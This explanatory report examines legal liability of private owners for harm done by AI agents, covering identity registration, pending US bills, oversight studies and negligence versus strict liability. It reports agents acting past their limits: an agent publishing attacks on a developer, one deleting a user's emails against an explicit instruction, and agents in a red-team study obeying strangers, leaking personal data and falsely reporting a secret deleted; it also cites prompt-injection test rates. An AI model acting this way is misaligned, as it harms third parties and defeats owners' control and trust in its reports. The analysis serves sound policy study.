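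A victim who has only an agent's identifier does not know whom to sue. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* therefore proposes "identity binding", which means checking somebody's legal identity and linking it to the agent, as a number plate links a car to a person. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it when somebody needs it for legal action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a registration scheme that would link each agent to an identified legal person and to the documents defining its authority. The European Union's register of high-risk AI, however, records the system and its provider, so it would not help a victim find a private owner.

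*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favors identifiers that software can generate cryptographically without a central provider. These would suit people who run their own agents. However, an identifier that anyone can generate may prove that two messages came from the same agent without revealing who owns that agent, so somebody still has to check the owner's identity.

### Two bills in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for organisations with agents on their networks. The standards would cover keeping an inventory of those agents, verifying who built and operates each one, and cutting off an agent's access, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office. They would be voluntary for most organisations,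 according to Sabin's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill would not require private owners to identify themselves, but it could help a victim indirectly if the business whose network an agent used had recorded who operated the agent.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act is mainly about letting consumers' agents use large online platforms. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes the bill's registry as a list of software providers that people could use to "establish human ownership" of agents. But the entry for a hosted agent would name the company, not the customer, so a victim would still need the company to disclose who the customer was.

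The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office published in June, would also require agents to keep real-time records of what they do and show them to the user on request. The draft gives victims no right to see the records, and it makes an exception for those the user has told the agent to delete, so an owner could erase the best evidence before anyone complained. A lawmaker who wanted the records to help victims would have to forbid deletion for a fixed period and let courts order disclosure. The draft would also stop an agent from passing its authority to another operator's agent without the user's express and specific permission, which would help with Ana's case by showing whether she had agreed to the hiring.

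| Scheme | What it requires or would require | Of whom | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog microchips, England | A numbered chip and up-to-date details in a database | Dog keepers | In force |
| Agent IDs (Chan and colleagues, 2024) | An identifier sent with the agent's requests and linked to related agents | Mainly companies that run agents for users | Research proposal |
| Identity binding (Chan and colleagues, 2025) | A verified legal identity linked to the agent | Users, where a service or law demands it | Research proposal |
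| Stop Rogue AI Act | Standards for finding, identifying and controlling agents | Federal agencies and contractors; voluntary for most others | Introduced in the House in September 2026; apparently not passed |
| AI AGENT Act | Registration with the Federal Trade Commission before an agent uses a large platform's special interface | Providers, including (in the June draft) people who run their own agents | Introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026 and sent to the Commerce Committee; apparently not passed |

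Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first. Sabin noted in September that other AI bills had made little progress this session.

### Privacy, anonymous speech and self-run software

Chan and colleagues warn that reducing anonymity could endanger people, deter whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. Their 2024 paper adds that a leaked database could expose users, that governments might demand names, and that someone whose identifier is stolen could be falsely accused and lack the expertise to rebut the accusation. A register run by the Federal Trade Commission also carries a political risk. Goodman argues that the agency is less independent since the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners, and that the registration requirement may assume more independence than the agency has.

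Registration would also help least where it would do least damage to privacy. Banks already check their customers' identities, so an agent that moves money can usually be traced to a named person. An agent that publishes articles may be traceable only to a pseudonymous account, but this is where anonymous speech most needs protection. An English judge can already make a *Norwich Pharmacal* order requiring a company innocently caught up in wrongdoing to disclose the wrongdoer's identity. American courts can order similar disclosure, but often require evidence of a real claim before they unmask an anonymous speaker. Lawmakers could build on these powers by requiring identity checks for agents that spend money or contact strangers at scale, and letting an intermediary release owners' names only under a court order. A public list of private owners would give victims little extra help and make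 the owners much easier to harass.

Software that people run themselves is the hardest to reach. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the problem to later work, suggesting only an automated service like the one that issues security certificates to websites. The draft AI AGENT Act covers people who operate agents for themselves, and might let them register by vouching for their own compliance. But it applies only to platforms with more than 50 million monthly American customers or subscribers, so it would not cover an agent's posts on its owner's blog. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill also does not address agents that control a user's browser and act as the user, which is how many personal agents work.

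Websites could refuse agents without identifiers, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, and the usual tests for telling people from software are unreliable. Registration would make it easy to find an owner who had forgotten about their agent, but an owner as secretive as MJ Rathbun's could probably avoid registering.

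## What an owner without technical training can be expected to do

A negligence claim against an owner depends on what a reasonable owner would have done. The claim is based on a duty of oversight, which means supervising the agent, limiting what it can do and stopping it when it goes wrong. Many owners have no technical training, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how well people do these things.

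Overseeing a personal agent includes choosing it, limiting its access, capping its spending, approving its actions, reading its logs, updating it, noticing trouble and stopping it. Much of this comes before the agent does anything. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance and planned tasks with their agents, as well as watching them work and reviewing the results. An owner who stops approving every step still has checking to do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the effort moves to deciding beforehand what the agent may do and repairing its mistakes afterwards.

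### Choosing an agent and limiting its access

Nobody appears to have tested whether ordinary buyers can tell a safe agent from a risky one, though the differences can be large. In 2026 a testing firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material that coding agents would read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checks on. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with comparable checks and 19.03% when the agent had full access. Anthropic commissioned this test of its own product, and OpenAI updated its checks soon afterwards, so the ranking deserves some caution. Either way, a buyer could not have seen the difference. It seems fair to expect owners to choose a product that is still maintained and to leave its safeguards on, but not to compare how well those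 safeguards work.

Limiting an agent's access can be difficult. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) points out that an OpenClaw agent on a personal computer can, by default, reach all the files, passwords and services there. An owner can put the agent on a separate machine, as MJ Rathbun's owner did, or in a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

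Many people who installed OpenClaw evidently did not secure it. The program normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and its documentation advises against opening it directly to the internet, but Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 installations on the public internet on 31 January 2026. The security company SecurityScorecard then found 40,214 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*), and by 12 February its count had passed 135,000 (Constantinescu, 2026, *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*).

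These counts don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows the total number of installations. Some belonged to companies or programmers, and attackers had not necessarily taken over the exposed ones. Constantinescu blames "convenience-first defaults", which is hard to reconcile with Censys's description of the normal setting. If Censys is right, owners or their hosting services must have exposed many of these installations themselves. A court would want to know which, since an owner who followed a hosting company's instructions is much less to blame than one who ignored a warning.

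Deciding what to connect to an agent is easier than configuring a sandbox. Anyone can understand that an agent without a bank login cannot get into the account, and an owner who only wants a news digest has no reason to give the agent access to their text messages, as Chris Boyd did.

There is little research on spending limits. A prepaid card is probably the simplest, because it works however the agent behaves and takes no technical knowledge to use. But an agent can still promise money it cannot pay, so a card limit would not have stopped Sebastian Heyneman's agent from agreeing to the Davos sponsorship. A card limit also would not protect someone whom an agent defames.

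### Approving what the agent does

Many agents ask for permission before they act, so a victim's lawyer will want to know what the owner approved. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people in the United States who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

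People who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach and still let nearly all the necessary actions through. A group that saw only the actions an AI reviewer had flagged blocked 53.9%. People who wrote their own rules in advance blocked the least, about 40%. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and private data, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Participants in every group still reported feeling in control.

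Participants in Yan's simulation were best at stopping publication. Among those who approved or rejected every action, about one in five let the assistant announce publicly that the user was travelling, while 88% let it call the airport without being asked. An owner who had to approve each blog post might well have stopped the attack on Scott Shambaugh, but MJ Rathbun's owner had told the agent not to ask. The simulation took about 11 minutes and did not put participants' own money at risk, so people might do better or worse over months of real use.

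People seem to tire of reviewing an agent's requests over a long session. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. In a separate experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, researchers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

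The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic was promoting the checker, which became the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checks. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even allowing for these limitations, clicking "approve" is weak evidence that an owner took care, and a court should not assume that an owner who relied on automatic checks was careless.

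People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 figures on jc-aiwiki, new Claude Code users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to check fewer individual actions and intervene when something looks wrong. According to a copy of the study's text in The Greek Courier (2026), some of the change may reflect people adjusting the default setting, which required manual approval at the time. Most of these users write software and can recognise a bad command, but someone whose agent manages their email may not know when to intervene.

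People seem to take plans more seriously than small requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 48 people supervising agents on live websites and found fewer problematic actions when supervision centred on a plan. Plan-based supervision helped less with correcting problems that had already appeared.

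*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also provides evidence that supervision works. People supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web design in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, which an owner can do without training. It therefore seems reasonable to expect owners to approve a plan and a few important actions, such as payments and publications, if the agent describes them in plain language. It is unrealistic to expect them to pay careful attention to the hundredth request of the day.

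### Reading logs and noticing trouble

An agent's logs can be valuable evidence after an accident but seldom help an owner prevent one. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. In one, employees of a large technology company used an agent that listed its steps as it worked. One participant, who was ordering pizza and sides, read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Ten of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings on aquarium passes produced a wrong answer. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

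In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an agent's finished work is faulty. They gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills an agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. Participants fixed 28 of 71 defects. Beginners fixed 16.7% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Previous experience with agents made no detectable difference. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect.

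An obvious failure made people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed half the hidden defects in tasks straight after a visible failure, but one in 11 when a task without errors came in between. These are small numbers, but they suggest that an owner's attention soon drifts when an agent is working well.

Owners are even worse at noticing when an outsider has turned the agent against them. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on tasks such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. An alert that interrupted their work raised the figure to 25%. People with technical expertise did slightly worse than everyone else.

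A court should hesitate to find an owner careless merely for missing a hidden error. But nobody needs training to understand a bank alert or an angry email from a stranger, so ignoring one is much harder to excuse. This counts against MJ Rathbun's owner, who knew about the criticism and left the agent running.

### Updating and stopping an agent

The evidence on whether owners install updates is indirect. Infosecurity Magazine reported that SecurityScorecard considered 63% of the OpenClaw installations it observed vulnerable, but that figure doesn't separate owners who had neglected an update from those who had chosen bad settings. A company that hosts an agent can update it without the owner's help. Someone who runs their own agent should install a security update when the program offers one, but can't be expected to work out how it will change the agent's behaviour.

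In February 2026, even an expert had trouble stopping an agent. Summer Yue, Meta's director of alignment, had used an OpenClaw agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, TechBriefly (2026) reports. She then connected it to her main inbox, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on "like I was defusing a bomb", she wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

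According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during "context compaction", when the software shortens a long conversation so that the model can keep working. The database describes an attempt to delete her emails, while TechBriefly reports that she lost more than 200.

Yue had tried the agent where little could go wrong and had told it to ask first. A court would probably praise both precautions, though this is one person's account of one accident. Her instruction was only a sentence in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. Yan draws the same lesson from the incident. It would be harsh to expect an untrained owner to know the difference between telling an agent not to delete emails and preventing it from deleting them.

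An untrained owner can learn how to switch the agent off before leaving it unattended. Unplugging a computer or changing an email password takes no expertise, although a new password may not disconnect an agent that is already logged in. The owner must be awake and near a suitable device to do either, so an agent that runs overnight needs tighter limits than one whose owner is watching it.

### What went wrong in *Agents of Chaos*

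Shapira and colleagues gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts and access to chat servers, and let them run commands on their own virtual machines. For two weeks in early 2026, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to break them. Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change its permissions. Other people could also write to the agents, and several of the worst failures began when an agent obeyed someone other than its owner.

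A researcher called Natalie emailed a secret to Ash, an agent owned by Chris, and later asked Ash to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After Natalie insisted and confirmed her request, Ash reset its entire mail setup, lost access to its own email and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Chris had not asked for any of this and had to reinstall the mail software.

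Another researcher used a made-up deadline to get Ash to list 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with the researcher. He then obtained the contents of nine. An agent called Jarvis refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email when asked for it directly, but disclosed it, along with a bank account number, when asked for the whole email.

Some attacks failed. For example, one agent refused to help fake the sender of an email. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so their study shows that agents can fail in these ways but not how often they do. OpenClaw was also at an early stage, and the researchers had deliberately given the agents broad permissions.

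Setting up the agents was "a messy, failure-prone process" even for AI researchers, who installed missing components by hand and sometimes needed other AI agents to fix problems. An untrained owner would probably have done no better. An owner can avoid much of the danger of strangers giving an agent instructions by not connecting a mailbox to an agent that takes their messages. But if the agent's job is to answer strangers, only the developer can make it reliably distinguish their requests from its owner's orders.

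### Whether inexperience is an excuse

In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), an English court held that a person who does his best may still be negligent. A farmer had built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him for weeks that it might catch fire, and he replied that he would chance it. The haystack ignited and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his own judgment and shouldn't suffer for lacking the highest intelligence. The judges asked what a person of ordinary prudence would have done. This standard is called objective because it doesn't depend on the defendant's own abilities.

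In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced driver. Mrs Weston was having her third lesson from a friend, Mr Nettleship, when she failed to straighten the wheel after a turn and hit a lamp post, breaking his kneecap. The court held her liable but halved his damages because he had shared control of the car. Lord Denning said of the learner driver that "his incompetent best is not good enough". Under the same approach, someone who connects an agent to their email for the first time would owe strangers as much care as an experienced owner.

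There is a good case for holding inexperienced owners to the same standard as everyone else. A victim doesn't know how experienced the owner is and suffers the same loss either way. A lower standard for beginners would reward people for not learning. Owners also choose whether to give an agent access to a bank account. Finally, judges would struggle to establish how much each owner understood about a product that may have changed since the accident.

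But Mrs Weston was learning a skill with settled standards. Drivers take a test, and Lord Denning openly relied on the fact that the law makes them insure against injuring others. Agent owners need no licence or insurance, and there is no agreed standard for a competent owner. Companies also sell agents on the promise that they need little supervision. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 2025 claim that ChatGPT's agent mode could handle "complex tasks from start to finish", and it is not unreasonable for a customer to believe that.

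Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, consider predicting how an agent will carry out a request difficult, if not impossible. That probably overstates the problem, since an owner can often foresee the general kind of harm without foreseeing the exact steps that lead to it. But a court that expected owners to predict every misstep would in effect impose strict liability.

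*Wells v Cooper* (1958) offers a better model than the driving case. A householder fitted a new handle to his back door. It came off when a tradesman pulled the door shut, and the tradesman fell and was hurt. The Court of Appeal held the householder to the standard of a reasonably competent amateur carpenter rather than a professional, and found him not liable. But the court added that some work is so specialised, and so dangerous when done badly, that a sensible householder would leave it to an expert.

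A court following *Wells* would ask what a sensible person without technical training would do with the agent. This standard is objective, so unusual carelessness or confusion would not excuse an owner. It also becomes more demanding as the job gets riskier. Letting an agent draft replies for its owner to send is like fitting a door handle. Putting an agent on the public internet when it has access to other people's messages is more like rewiring a house, and an owner who can't do it safely should get help or not do it.

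In the United States, the Restatement (Third) of Torts lets courts take account of a defendant's above-average skill or knowledge, so a judge could have held Yue to a higher standard if the emails had been somebody else's. In the studies, though, people with training also missed many hidden errors. Holding an owner to an expert's standard would therefore often make little difference if the only complaint was that they missed such an error, but it would matter more if they had left the agent open to the internet.

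### Private owners and the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives some oversight duties to a "deployer", a person or organisation using an AI system under its own authority. The definition in article 3(4) excludes anyone using the system for a personal, non-professional activity, and article 2(10) also exempts individuals from deployers' obligations when their use is purely personal. A hobbyist running an agent like MJ Rathbun would therefore probably have no duties as a deployer.

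Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months. A freelancer whose agent sends invoices is a deployer, because the use is professional, but an invoicing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. So even many people who use agents for work will fall outside article 26.

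The Act mainly regulates how companies and public bodies make and use AI systems, and leaves national law to decide whether a careless person must compensate a victim. Its exemption for private people therefore doesn't show that European lawmakers considered it unreasonable to make them supervise AI, though an owner might argue that it does. The exemption does put victims of private owners at a disadvantage, because breach of a statutory duty helps to prove fault in many legal systems, and these victims cannot rely on such a breach.

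### Precautions for owners and developers

Data & Society advises organisations to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to make it meaningful. A private owner has authority over the agent but often lacks the rest. A primer from the Social Science Research Council similarly argues against leaving oversight to individual users, who would need enough knowledge, visibility and control to step in before a small error becomes serious. Developers can make up for some of what owners lack, but only owners decide what to use their agents for and which accounts to connect.

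The precautions listed below for owners are mostly choices made before starting the agent and responses to obvious warnings. None requires an owner to find hidden errors. A court should hold an owner to a precaution only if the product made it reasonably easy to take. Someone who removes a product's safeguards, or builds an agent from downloaded parts, has taken on some of the developer's work and should be liable for doing it badly.

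| Precautions an untrained owner can fairly be held to | Precautions only a developer can supply |
|---|---|
| Choose a maintained product and leave its safeguards on | Safe default settings, and plain warnings about known dangers |
| Connect only the accounts the task needs, and keep the agent off the public internet | Limits that the software enforces even if the agent loses an instruction |
| Use a prepaid card or a low card limit | A cap on what the agent can agree to pay, as well as on what it spends |
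| Review the plan, and approve payments and public posts | Few requests, in plain language, with automatic checks on dangerous actions |
| Keep the agent's records, especially after a complaint | Accurate records that the agent cannot rewrite |
| Install security updates when the program offers them | Prompt security fixes, and notice of changes in the agent's behaviour |
| Read complaints and bank alerts, and act on them | Alerts that interrupt the owner, and protection against strangers' instructions |
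| Learn how to switch the agent off, and do so at the first clear sign of harm | A stop button that works from a phone and does not depend on the agent's cooperation |

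## Choosing between negligence and strict liability for owners

When a careful owner's agent harms a stranger, the stranger bears the loss under negligence and the owner bears it under strict liability. A lawmaker choosing between the two rules needs to know how each would affect owners' behavior, as well as which is fairer.

### Taking more care and using an agent less

Shavell (1980) pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that people can reduce a risk either by taking more care over an activity or by doing less of it. Both rules encourage care, because a careless person has to pay under either, but only strict liability gives a careful person a reason to do less of the activity.

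In Shavell's driving example, careful drivers still occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence they owe nothing for those accidents, so they may go for a drive "on a mere whim" although every extra mile puts somebody at risk. A strictly liable driver pays for every accident, and so makes only the trips worth more than their expected harm. An agent's owner makes a similar choice when deciding how many tasks to give it or whether to leave it running overnight.

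The mathematics is short. Let x be the care an owner takes and y the amount they use the agent. Let l(x) be the expected harm to strangers per unit of use, and a(x, y) what the agent is worth to its owner after the cost of care. The overall benefit is then:

a(x, y) − y · l(x)

A strictly liable owner pays victims y · l(x), so their net benefit equals the overall net benefit, and whatever is best for them is also best overall. Under negligence, an owner who takes the required care, x₀, pays victims nothing. They therefore choose y to maximize a(x₀, y), adding tasks until one more is worth nothing to them, even though each task carries some risk to strangers.

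Courts could in theory treat excessive use as negligence, but Shavell doubts they could determine how many miles someone ought to drive. Similarly, a judge can say that an owner should have capped an agent's spending, but would find it much harder to say that 40 tasks a day is reasonable and 60 is not. Shavell mentions two partial remedies. Courts can demand somewhat more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which makes the activity less attractive, and legislatures can combine negligence with a tax on use. Companies that charge for AI models by usage could collect such a tax fairly easily, but it would be hard to collect from someone running a downloaded model at home.

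Victims can sometimes prevent accidents too. Negligence gives them a reason to, because they bear the loss whenever the owner was careful. Strict liability alone would remove that reason, at least for losses that money can fully compensate. Shavell's solution is to let the owner escape liability if the victim was careless. Victims then take care under either rule, and the only remaining advantage of negligence is that it also gives them a reason to expose themselves to the risk less often. Shavell proves that no rule based on the loss and each side's care can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability with this defence is therefore better when reducing the owner's activity matters more than reducing the victim's.

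Shavell uses this result to explain why keepers of wild animals are strictly liable. Keeping a tiger is unusual and dangerous, while the people it might hurt are doing ordinary things. Most victims of agents are also doing ordinary things. Nobody would want Scott Shambaugh to review less code to avoid being attacked by an agent. Some victims can do more to protect themselves. A business that receives an odd invoice from an agent can check it before paying, and reducing its award if it didn't would give it a reason to check.

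The model makes the simplifying assumptions that courts judge care correctly, lawsuits cost nothing and people don't mind a small chance of a very large bill. Shavell acknowledges that the analysis does not explain why negligence is the usual rule and suggests that the cost of extra claims may be part of the reason.

### The Hand test and a worked example

American courts often decide whether somebody was negligent with a test from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. As Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, explains it, a person is liable only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the harm's expected cost. In symbols, omitting a precaution is negligent if:

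B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so P should be how much the precaution would have reduced the probability of harm.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a stranger a $20,000 loss. The expected loss is $400 a year. These figures and the ones that follow are invented.

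- A skilled owner can review the agent's work at a cost of $150 in time. This halves the risk to 1% and saves $200, so omitting the review is negligent.
- An untrained owner spends the same $150 but misses most problems, as people in the supervision studies often did. The risk falls only to 1.8%, which saves $40, so omitting the review is not negligent.
- The developer can add a safeguard for $20 that cuts the risk to 0.5% and saves $300.

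| Owner and rule | What the owner does | Owner's expected cost | Victim's expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, negligence | Reviews | $150 | $200 | $350 |
| Skilled but careless, negligence | Skips the review and pays for the harm | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| Untrained, negligence | Skips the review | $0 | $400 | $400 |
| Skilled, strict liability | Reviews and pays for the remaining harm | $350 | $0 | $350 |
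| Untrained, strict liability | Skips the review and pays for the harm | $400 | $0 | $400 |
| Either, negligence, with the safeguard | Pays $20 more for the agent | $20 | $100 | $120 |
| Either, strict liability, with the safeguard | Pays $20 more for the agent and pays for the remaining harm | $120 | $0 | $120 |

Strict liability moves the $400 cost from the victim to the untrained owner. The owner still won't review anything, because reviewing costs $150 and saves only $40, but the added cost affects whether they use the agent at all. If the agent is worth $300 a year to them, they will use it under negligence, even though it costs strangers more than that. Under strict liability, they will give it up or look for a safer one.

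The example also shows the danger of holding untrained owners to an expert's standard. A court that did so would find the owner negligent for skipping the review. The owner would then do the review, because its $150 cost is less than the $400 they would otherwise expect to pay. The total cost would rise to $510, with $150 spent on a nearly useless review and $360 of harm remaining.

A negligence claim against the skilled owner could fail on causation. The owner's review would have prevented half the accidents, so the chance that it would have prevented any particular one is exactly 50%, and a court may require proof that skipping it "more likely than not" caused the harm. If the claim failed, the owner would have no financial reason to review. Herbosch suggests the approach some courts take in medical cases, where they award the loss multiplied by the probability that the doctor's mistake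 caused it. The victim would then receive half the loss, or $10,000, and the owner would expect to pay $200 a year for skipping the review, which is still more than the review costs.

### When an owner's liability reaches the developer

The developer's $20 safeguard is by far the best precaution in the example. Strict liability for owners could lead the developer to add it even if nobody sued the developer. An untrained owner who expects to pay $400 a year in damages would pay up to $300 extra for an agent with the safeguard, so the developer could profit by adding it. Under negligence, the same owner expects to pay no damages and so gains nothing from the safeguard. A skilled owner would pay up to $150 for it even under negligence, because a review would no longer be worth its cost once the risk had fallen to 0.5%.

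This works only if owners can tell which agents are safer. In an example from Shavell, diners bear their own losses from food poisoning and know how common it is overall, but can't tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. A restaurant then has no reason to spend more on hygiene, because it can't charge more for its meals. Strictly liable owners would be in the diners' position. A buyer could not have seen the differences that Trajectory Labs found between coding agents. If owners cannot see such differences, strict liability will discourage them from using safe and unsafe agents alike. Independent safety ratings would help, as would lower insurance premiums for safer agents.

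Negligence may be enough when the difference in safety between versions of an agent is obvious. A $20 safeguard that saves $300 easily passes the Hand test, so a court could find an owner careless for choosing the version without it. Strict liability adds most when an attentive owner or an insurer could discover the difference but a victim could not prove that the owner should have known about it. Under either rule, an owner who has no money, or who thinks nobody will trace them, has little reason to buy a safer agent.

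### Whether strict dog-bite laws reduce bites

If Shavell is right, strict dog-bite statutes should lead some people to keep gentler dogs, or none. *Table of Dog Bite Strict Liability Statutes* (Wisch and Conley, 2025) lists about 36 American states with such statutes, so researchers could compare them with the more than a dozen states without one. But no published study seems to isolate how these statutes affect the number of bites.

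It would be difficult to measure whether strict liability statutes reduce dog bites. States differ in how many dogs they have, how strictly they enforce leash laws and how reliably they record bites. Their statutes also cover different animals, injuries and places. Household insurance often pays the claim, so the owner may bear little of the cost unless the insurer charges more for a risky dog. A study of a state that changed its law would be more convincing than a comparison of states at one moment. Researchers could study New York, where *Flanders* allowed negligence claims, though this would test the effect of negligence rather than of a strict statute.

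A legislature that copies dog-bite law can therefore expect more victims to receive compensation, but it has no direct evidence that the law will prevent harm. This lack of evidence is a serious problem if the main argument for strict liability is that it will make owners more careful about using agents. It matters less if the argument is that owners should pay for the harm.

### Whether agents are already too common

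Even without a statute, American courts impose strict liability for some dangerous activities, such as blasting. They generally require that the activity be uncommon and that it remain highly dangerous even when people take reasonable care. Personal agents may be too common to qualify. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Restatement (Third) of Torts excludes any activity in common use, whereas the previous edition treated commonness as one factor among six.

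*The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) argues that courts should drop this requirement. The example above suggests why. If one agent causes an expected $400 of harm a year, a million of them cause an expected $400 million, which strengthens the case for discouraging wasteful use.

A reasonable argument for strict liability draws on the legal scholar George Fletcher, who explained it as a response to risks that one person imposes on others without facing a similar risk in return. Drivers endanger one another about equally, and owners of agents might eventually do the same. But many people now receive messages from agents without running one, and an owner whose agent publishes attacks exposes strangers to far more risk than one whose agent books restaurants. Judges who follow the newer Restatement would probably still refuse to make ordinary owners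 strictly liable, so a legislature would have to make the change.

### What legal scholars recommend, and for whom

Scholars disagree about the right standard partly because they have different defendants in mind. Many write about companies that build AI, and their arguments do not always apply to a person running an agent on a home computer.

David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, made an early case for strict liability in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). He wrote mainly about driverless cars, and about accidents that nobody could trace to a human mistake. He would have held manufacturers strictly liable rather than private owners.

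Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, again favours treating an AI system like an employee, which would make more owners liable as agents spread. Lior also argues that courts should define foreseeable harm broadly, because AI systems are known to sometimes pursue the wrong goal, even if nobody can predict exactly how. Lior worries that companies and users could otherwise avoid liability altogether. A broad definition would remove much of the protection that foreseeability gives private owners in negligence cases. The victim would still have to prove that the owner was careless, unless the court also treated the AI system like an employee.

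Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, would make developers strictly liable for most harm but judge "deployers", the people who put agents to use, by negligence. Deployers include private individuals, such as the driver of a semi-autonomous car. A deployer's duty would grow with their understanding of the risk, and in simple cases it would come close to strict liability. Herbosch rejects strict liability for all deployers because it could not account for how much each one knew. A bystander who never chose to deal with the AI would have a claim against both the developer and the deployer.

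This approach fits the two owners in the example well, since the Hand test already requires more care from the one who can review effectively. But if the duty depended on what an owner actually understands, owners could reduce it by ignoring warnings. Herbosch's shorter article refers instead to users' "capacity to make informed deployment decisions", which is better because an owner who could easily have read a warning had that capacity.

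Shavell's reasoning also conflicts with Herbosch's. The less an owner can achieve by supervising an agent, the more it matters whether they use it at all, and negligence has little effect on that decision. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that monitoring may not work on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. If so, only strict liability could do much to change the behaviour of the owners Herbosch would treat most leniently. It may still be unfair to make them pay for harm they could have avoided only by not using the agent.

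Ramakrishnan defends a modified negligence rule for developers of the general-purpose models that agents run on. One argument is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, while many of the benefits go to other people. A developer might therefore make a chatbot too reluctant to answer questions about safe doses of medicine. Shavell would keep strict liability and subsidise the benefits, but Ramakrishnan doubts that a government could target subsidies precisely enough.

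This argument is weaker for private owners, who usually receive most of the benefit themselves. One exception is MJ Rathbun's owner, whose agent offered free bug fixes to scientific software. Good fixes would have helped many people without earning the owner anything. Strict liability would discourage that kind of volunteering more than it would discourage using an agent to shop.

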